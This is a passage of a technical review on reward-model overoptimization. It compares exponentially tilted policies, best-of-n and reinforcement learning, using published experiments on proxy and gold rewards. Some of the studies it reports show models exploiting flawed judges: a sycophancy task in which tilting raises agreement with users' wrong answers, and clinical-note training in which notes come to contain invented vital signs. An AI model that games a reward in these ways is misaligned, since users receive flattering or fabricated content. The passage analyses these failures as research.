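At μ = 5, Best-of-Poisson uses six draws on average and reaches an average rank of 0.840 at a KL of 0.8334 nats. A policy tilted by rank, not by raw score, reaches the same average rank at 0.8329 nats. The best-of-n formula gives 0.847 nats at that average rank, so ordinary best-of-n was already close to the tilted policy.

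### How peak gold reward grows with preference data

Aouad and colleagues used reweighting to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, introduced in the previous section, the gold gain from M comparisons grows at most like √min(KL, log M).

The paper also shows that the bound is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes M comparisons and gives their full ranking. For M = 300,000, that is about 775 responses, while the upper bound allows for 600,000, the number in M separate pairs. The logarithm of 775 is about half that of 600,000, so the two gains differ by a factor of only about √2. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well once M is large. The paper recommends a KL budget that grows like log M.

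The experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold reward and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the reference policy. For each of 1,000 training prompts, 600 responses were sampled and paired off, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, with whole prompts added to increase M. In some runs, the response with the higher gold reward always won. In others, the winner was drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

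They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and swept n for best-of-n and λ for tilting. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain in the sweep, and they fitted a + b√log M to ten such peaks. The table gives R², the share of variation in the peaks that each fit explains.

| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
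| 0.6B | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Growth proportional to M or √M fits much worse than √log M. For the 0.6B proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, R² is 0.571 for M and 0.803 for √M. However, log M gives 0.990 in the same setting, and with noisy labels it fits slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-n, and 0.949 against 0.947 for tilting). None of the 0.6B comparisons between log M and √log M is statistically significant. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fits significantly better.

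A curve linear in √log M is hard to distinguish from one linear in log M here because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over the experiment. Over that range, a straight line in log M matches √log M with an error of at most about 2% of its total rise. There is therefore strong evidence that peak gold reward grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root.

The fits also leave most of the theory untested. They use only the peaks, so they don't test the √KL part of the bound, and their intercept is free, so they don't test the predicted size of the gain. More seriously, the test prompts were new, so the theory's assumption of independent rewards, taken literally, implies no gain. The proxies must have generalized from one response to another. The slow growth is a useful empirical finding, but the fits don't show that the theory explains it correctly.

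Aouad and colleagues also plotted the gold scores for four test prompts. All four distributions were left-skewed, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. For the most skewed one, a policy tilted by the gold reward itself would raise the mean gold score by about 1.2 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 1 nat, compared with 1.41 for a Gaussian distribution.

### An error added by hand

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their samplers on an artificial proxy. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the gold reward. The proxy equaled the gold reward except among the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where they reversed the order. They measured success by the probability that the selected summary's gold reward was at least 10% higher than that of a random one.

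Under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, this measure rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ avoided much of the decline. Because the error at the top of the scale was added deliberately, the experiment tests the paper's tuning method but gives no evidence about how real reward models fail.

The error is also fairly mild. When the reversed group is the top 5% of summaries, the highest proxy score goes to the worst summary in that group, which still beats about 95% of all the summaries. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuned soft best-of-n had a 10% advantage in this case from about n = 50. Average gold rank could not have improved by that much, because best-of-n could gain at most about five percentage points.

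### Small proxies trained on noisy preferences

Their second experiment used learned proxies. The reference policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the gold reward was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM, with no label noise or 25% random noise. Four random seeds per setting gave 32 proxies. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

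Some gold reward curves rose and then fell, including some without label noise. This pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Other curves declined from the start. In some runs with noisy labels and 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons, gold reward fell or stayed flat before rising at large n, a pattern the authors call "reward grokking."

Khalaf and colleagues suggest that gold reward may decline immediately because errors appear earlier when a proxy is trained on more data. A simpler reading is that those proxies had failed at their training task. Best-of-two returns whichever of two responses the proxy scores higher, so it can lower gold reward only if the higher-scored response is worse on average. The proxy must then be doing worse than a coin toss when each pair is weighted by its gap in gold reward. Training on comparisons should prevent this, even with a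 quarter of the labels flipped. An immediate decline is therefore a sign of a bad proxy, which a developer could detect before optimizing by checking the reference covariance.

The late rises are harder to interpret. The highest proxy scores may have been more reliable than other high scores. But as n approaches the pool size, the average depends on about one response per prompt, and neighboring points on the curve reuse the same responses, so the curve would also rise smoothly if those responses happened to be better by chance. The paper leaves the question to future work.

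### Strong and weak reward models

Aminian and colleagues compared two existing reward models as proxies for harmlessness. The small language model Olmo-2 1B answered prompts from AttaQ, a dataset of adversarial questions. Soft best-of-n selected among the answers using either ArmoRM 8B, the stronger reward model, or Beaver 7B, the weaker one. GPT-4o provided the gold reward by rating each answer from 0 (harmful) to 2 (safe).

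With the weaker reward model, gold reward fell when n was large, and a moderate λ reduced the fall. This is expected if the proxy's highest scores are its least reliable, because soft selection often passes over the top-scoring answer. However, the gold reward was crude. The judge's printed instructions define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then require a 1, 2 or 3, and this mismatch may have added further errors.

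The paper gives upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible gold reward. For best-of-n, the bound depends on the proxy's largest error on any response. For soft best-of-n, it depends on an exponentially weighted average of the squared errors, plus a term for not always choosing the best response. The second bound is lower under some conditions, but that doesn't prove soft best-of-n performs better, so the experiment is more direct evidence. The paper also defines overoptimization as any nonzero proxy error, so its theorems on "overoptimization" don't imply that gold reward falls.

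### Envelope sampling: one reweighted task and one trained

Dandapanthula and colleagues ran two experiments on their envelope method for choosing which outputs experts should label. Only the sycophancy experiment used exact tilting.

In that experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The experiment allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. With only two outputs, the tilted policy could be calculated from reference probabilities read directly from the model, without sampling, so the limits on pools do not apply.

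The reference model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting by the judge's score at λ = 4 raised this to 37.7%. If every question had the same error rate, that change would need a KL of only 0.67 nats. The authors then corrected the judge on labeled answers and tilted again:

| Labels used to correct the judge | Wrong answers at λ = 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
| 256 drawn from the reference model | above 33% |
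| 256 drawn from the envelope | 2.1% |

Sampling from the reference model does badly because 97% of the draws are correct answers, where the judge's scores need no correction. Labeling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope but more than 14,000 from the reference model. The experiment shows how much harm a rare, overrated answer can do. Because each question has two outputs, gold reward on any one question can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant as λ grows, so it can't peak.

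The clinical-note results come from training. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from consultation transcripts, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored them for completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physician. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes, drawn from either the reference model or the envelope. Qwen3-4B was then trained against each revised judge with DPO for up to 128 updates, using three random seeds.

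Completeness scores rose with both types of labels. With reference-model labels, the share of notes containing at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and the gold score fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With envelope labels, the share fell to 1.0% and the gold score was 0.658. The gold score was 0.095 higher with envelope labels than with reference-model labels (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150).

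The envelope may be only partly responsible for the result. Its samples were drawn from a model already optimized against the original judge, and about 80% of them were accepted, so the probability it gives any set of notes can differ from that model's by at most about 20 percentage points. According to the paper, labeling the optimized model's own notes also works in this task. The reweighting toward rarer outputs matters more when the judge's errors vary in size.

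### Which gold curves appeared

The best-supported pattern is that gold reward rises and then falls as optimization increases. Khalaf and colleagues found this pattern with learned proxies, and Aminian and colleagues saw gold reward fall at large n with an off-the-shelf reward model. Neither experiment trained a policy, so errors in the reward can cause overoptimization even without instability or failure in reinforcement learning.

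These falls do not by themselves show that the errors depended on gold reward. The guarantee that independent errors never lower gold reward applies to exact tilting, and both studies used best-of-n or related samplers. A fall under exact tilting would rule out independence. The sycophancy experiment shows such a fall, but only because its judge was told to reward agreement. Aouad and colleagues tilted with learned proxies, but their fits use only the height of each peak, so they don't show whether gold reward then fell or levelled off.

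None of these studies tested whether a gold curve looks more like the smooth quadratic peak or the sudden collapse from rare overrated outputs. Existing pools of scored responses could partly test this, because they contain all the data needed for the previous section's comparison of the peak with the initial straight line in √KL. With 8,192 roughly Gaussian scores per prompt, the test would be reliable only for peaks within about the first 3 nats.

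## Trained policies compared with the tilted policy

Reweighting produces the tilted policy by construction. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, and is not guaranteed to end near the tilted policy.

### Three predictions to test

If training reaches the tilted policy, a plot of log(π(y)/π0(y)) against reward for the outputs to one prompt is a straight line with slope 1/β. Checking this requires only the two models' log-probabilities for some sampled outputs and the scores used in training. Any policy that can produce the same outputs as π0 is a tilt of π0 by the reward β log(π/π0), so the check is informative only if the scores are defined independently of the policy.

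The frontier should also have slope β. Suppose two runs use penalties β₁ > β₂. If each run finds the best policy for its own penalty, then going from the first policy to the second,

β₂ ≤ (increase in expected reward)/(increase in KL) ≤ β₁.

The proof compares the two policies on each objective in turn. It holds within any limited class of policies, so a violation means that at least one run had not converged, but passing the test doesn't show that either policy is tilted.

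Tilted policies differ only in β, so runs with different penalties should lie on a single curve when we plot either proxy or gold reward against KL.

We can also estimate K from a pool of scored reference outputs. The trained policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy is then K(1/β) − E_π(U)/β + KL(π ‖ π0), by the identity used to prove that the tilted policy is optimal.

Suppose π0 passes a verifier 10% of the time and β = 0.2. Then K(1/β) = K(5) = 2.76, and the tilted policy passes 94% of the time with a KL divergence from π0 of 1.96 nats. If a trained policy passes 90% of the time and its KL divergence from π0 is 3 nats, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is 2.76 − 4.5 + 3 = 1.26 nats.

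### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations as reference policies and a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

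Let d be √KL. They fitted one formula for each method, with coefficients that they call α and β and that appear here as c and k:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(c₁ − c₂d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(k₁ − k₂ log d)

The first formula has the same form as the quadratic gold model. Under the second, gold reward peaks at d = exp(k₁/k₂ − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. As proxies got larger, k₂ fell smoothly while k₁ hardly changed. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

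The authors chose both formulas by trying alternatives. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, where the small-KL expansion gives a finite one, and the authors accept that the formula probably fails there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits the win rates of policies trained directly on preferences, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well. The logarithm is therefore a convenient way to summarize the results, but its fit is weak evidence about the mechanism.

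### What the KL penalty did

Nearly all of these PPO runs had no KL penalty (β = 0). Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so the published curves show policies still moving toward that optimum.

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. With strong penalties the KL levelled off, as the theory predicts. At a given KL, gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early, but proxy reward was higher with a penalty than without. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

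The gold results agree with the single-curve prediction, but the proxy results contradict it. Two tilted policies with the same KL must have the same proxy reward, so at least the unpenalized policies were below the frontier. The comparison with best-of-n also suggests that the trained policies were below the frontier, because reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar improvement and best-of-n cannot be above the frontier. Yang and colleagues cite later work in which best-of-n also achieved the better trade-off. The experiment did not test the slope of the frontier or the log ratios.

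Proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL under both methods, as it would with Gaussian scores, although no simple formula fitted it well. For best-of-n, the curve of proxy reward against √KL bent slightly downward, so the proxies' upper tails were probably a little thinner than Gaussian. Gaussian scores would make the curve bend slightly upward, because the gain divided by √KL rises from 1.28σ at n = 2 to 1.34σ at n = 10,000.

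### Early stopping

Imagine an idealized trainer that raises each output's log-probability at a rate equal to its reward, apart from a shared constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. After training for time t without a penalty,

log(π(y)/π0(y)) = tU(y) − K(t),

which is exactly the tilted policy at λ = t. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that log-probability ratios change linearly under idealized learning dynamics. With a penalty, the policy is still tilted at every moment, but with

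λ(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β.

This is close to t at first and levels off at 1/β, so all runs follow the same path and the penalty determines only where they stop. That matches the gold scores. KL is initially proportional to t², and Gao and colleagues observed roughly quadratic growth with the number of steps.

A run can therefore have a low KL for reasons unrelated to β. For example, with Gaussian scores, σ = 1 and β = 0.01, the tilted policy has λ = 100 and a KL of 5,000 nats. A run that stops at t = 4.5 has λ = 4.4 and a KL of 9.7 nats, which the penalty barely reduced from the 10.1 nats it would have had without one. A developer could discover this by plotting log ratios against reward, since the slope would be 4.4 instead of 100. PPO also slows the growth of KL, whatever β is, because it limits how far each update moves from a recent policy.

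Ordinary gradient ascent does not follow the tilted path. If the policy has one adjustable parameter (a logit) per output, each parameter changes at the rate π(y)(U(y) − E_π(U)). The factor π(y) makes rare outputs slow to move. For the three clinical notes, this calculation compares an unpenalized gradient run, stopped at 0.25 nats, with the tilted policy:

| Policy at 0.25 nats | Summary | Complete note | Invented diagnosis | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
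|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent, stopped early | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

With a penalty of β = 1, the run converges to the tilted policy. The penalty thus raises proxy reward at the same KL, as it did in the PPO runs. Here it also lowers gold reward, because the stopped run had barely begun to exploit the judge's mistake. If the rare note had been excellent, stopping early would have lowered gold reward as well as proxy reward.

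### Outputs that training never samples

The tilted policy gives weight to every high-scoring output, including those never sampled in training. Suppose π0 solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy would solve it 96% of the time. But if the developer samples five responses to the problem on each of ten passes through the data, there is only a 5% chance that any of the 50 is correct. When all five responses in a pass fail, their rewards are equal, and an algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt learns nothing from them.

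Failing to sample rare outputs can also protect a policy from those whose reward is too high. The policy may never start to collapse toward a one-in-a-million output, at least until training makes that output more likely for some other reason.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* reports that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, concentrates on one solution after finding it and stops exploring alternatives.

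### Limited model classes

To reproduce the tilted policy, a network must multiply each next token's reference probability by the mean of exp(λU) over continuations sampled from π0, and then normalize. This mean depends on whole continuations, so the network has to predict it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the case where the reward is log π0(y), so the tilted policy is proportional to π0(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This differs from sampling each token at a lower temperature, because the tilted policy gives more weight to tokens whose continuations are concentrated on a few likely texts.

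Dymetman used a toy model to compute exactly how a limited policy class affects training. Each output has three tokens from a vocabulary of three and is valid if its first and last tokens match. The reference policy produces a valid output 35% of the time. In the trained policy, the last token can depend only on the middle one. At λ = 5, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three outputs that repeat a single token, and at λ = 10 it put 97% on one of them.

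Some narrowing is unavoidable, since a fully valid policy in this class can produce at most three of the nine valid outputs. The collapse from three to one is a failure of optimization. A policy that produced all three in their reference proportions would be just as valid and closer to π0, so it scores higher on the objective at every β. Dymetman emphasizes the limited class, but he also saw collapse when the class contained the target. Starting from the solution at a moderate λ substantially reduced the collapse.

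### Penalties that pull towards a different policy

Developers estimate KL from sampled tokens, and training with an accurate estimate can still move the policy in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimators. With r = π0/π for each token, K1 is −log r and K3 is r − 1 − log r. Both equal the KL on average. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly.

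Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without any pull towards π0, whatever the value of β. K3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular. For one-token outputs, its average gradient is that of KL(π0 ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum under that penalty:

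π(y) = βπ0(y)/(Λ − U(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is not an exponential tilt. For a pass/fail reward with a 1% base rate, the success rate is 10% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.1, while the tilted policy's success rates are 2.7% and 99.6%.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination. K1 in the reward trained stably and performed better than the biased combinations, including on science questions outside the training domain. K1 in the loss was often unstable, and K3 in the reward collapsed. K3 in the loss was also stable despite being biased, so stable training does not show that the policy is approaching the tilted policy.

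GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that this weakens the KL penalty as the policy concentrates, and that the policies where training can settle are not exponential tilts. With pass/fail rewards and a success rate s, the effective penalty is β√(s(1 − s)), which is half of β at 50% success and about a tenth of β at 99%.

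### A moving reference policy

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so the reported KL can understate how far the policy has moved from the original. With Gaussian scores and an unchanged reward, each completed round adds to λ, so the values of √KL add up. After four rounds of 1 nat each, the KL from the original policy is 16 nats.

Gao and colleagues make the same assumption about √KL to estimate the value of collecting new human feedback between rounds. If k₁ and k₂ stay constant, dividing a total distance d into k rounds adds k₂d log k to the gold gain. They leave testing the assumption to future work.

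### How narrow is the optimum?

Trained models often lose variety, and part of the reason may be that the objective's optimum has little variety itself. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two outputs by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. A perfectly optimized policy would therefore concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs, even when the differences in score are mostly noise in the reward model.

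*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the tilted policy cannot collapse because it gives every output some probability. This is true only in a technical sense, since an output with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never be seen in practice.

Pass/fail rewards behave differently, because the tilted policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions as π0 at every β. Dymetman shows that the KL from the filtered model (his name for π0 conditioned on passing) to the tilted policy is log(1 + ((1 − p)/p)e^(−1/β)), where p is the base success rate. At p = 0.01 and β = 0.1 this is only 0.0045 nats, so the tilted policy nearly matches the filtered model. If almost all of π0's correct answers to a problem use one method, so do almost all of the tilted policy's, and lowering β doesn't make them more varied.

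Small differences in success rate can still matter a great deal if training cannot change how the policy carries out each strategy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies a phase of training in which probability moves between strategies while the mix of solutions within each stays fixed. Suppose two strategies succeed 90% and 80% of the time. The full tilted policy drops the failures from both, so the odds between the strategies change by a factor of at most 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. With fixed mixes, each strategy acts as a single output whose reward is the strategy's average, and at β = 0.01 the odds change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

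### Signs of departure in recent runs

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Over a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which π0 already favored. The tilted policy would have kept the reference odds between the two answers, so if π0 produced both at an appreciable rate, the collapse arose in training, although the authors attribute it to the objective. With equal rewards and a small β, hardly anything pulls the policy back when sampling favors one answer by chance.

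Results in mathematics and coding suggest a similar departure. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on pass/fail rewards raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts, sometimes below the base model's. A tilted policy's chance can't fall below the reference policy's, because at every λ above zero its success rate on each problem is at least as high. However, a network may reach the optimum on its training problems and still generalize badly to new ones, so the comparison isn't perfect.

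*ARMOR* (2026) measured KL in both directions across training runs with different KL penalties β. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π0), but KL(π0 ‖ π) fell much more slowly and remained disproportionately large. For a tilted policy, the two divergences are almost equal near the reference policy π0. With a pass/fail reward that π0 passes half the time, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the tilted policy's KL(π ‖ π0) from 0.69 to 0.11 nats and KL(π0 ‖ π) from 4.31 to 0.12 nats, so KL(π0 ‖ π) should fall faster. The measurements suggest that training nearly eliminated some outputs that a tilted policy would have kept.

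### Training towards a chosen distribution

If the optimum is too narrow, a developer can change the reward so that the tilted policy has the desired shape. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a likely output z among those scoring above a threshold, and give every other output y above the threshold the reward

U(z) + β log(π0(z)/π0(y)).

After tilting, all these outputs are equally likely. In the task with two answers, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Changing the target changed the trained policy in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the target matters even when training does not reach it. On open-ended chat prompts, the improvements over the closest baseline under the usual KL penalty were about the size of the standard errors. The method discards the reference policy's preferences among acceptable outputs, so an awkward text just above the threshold becomes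 as likely as a natural one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. With this change, outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards even without a KL penalty, so the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

Other researchers keep the target but change how they train the policy towards it. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of KL that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes, which penalizes the policy little for missing parts of the target. They train directly towards the filtered model, using a range of divergences. According to Dymetman, a coauthor, the divergences closer to KL(target ‖ π) preserved more diversity but lost some precision. The loss of precision can be large. In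 his three-token model, the policy that minimizes this divergence produces valid output only 39% of the time, barely more often than π0. GX-Chen and colleagues add that the direction of KL matters only when the policy cannot match the target, because a flexible enough policy trained to the optimum reaches the target with either direction.

Tomihari and Sato sample from the target and train a network on the samples with ordinary supervised learning. In their reasoning experiments, the trained network could match or exceed direct sampling from the target while using much less compute per answer.

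### A description or an upper limit?

On one reading, the tilted policy is a useful description of trained models. Under the idealized trainer, it is exact even for runs that stop early, provided we estimate λ from the log ratios instead of assuming it equals 1/β. The shared gold curve in Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment and the response of trained policies to a redesigned reward both fit this reading.

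The other reading treats the tilted policy's proxy reward only as an upper limit on what a trained policy can reach at the same KL. This limit holds however the policy was trained, and this is the safer reading of the existing runs, which used much more KL than the frontier requires for their proxy reward. The limit does not apply to gold reward. In the clinical-note example, the stopped gradient run had less proxy reward than the tilted policy at the same KL but more than twice the gold reward.

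The tilted policy's predictions may transfer better to trained policies if they don't involve KL. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. The tilting model suggests that the curves are more alike because, for any method that treats outputs with the same proxy score alike, gold reward depends only on the proxy scores the method produces, not on its KL.
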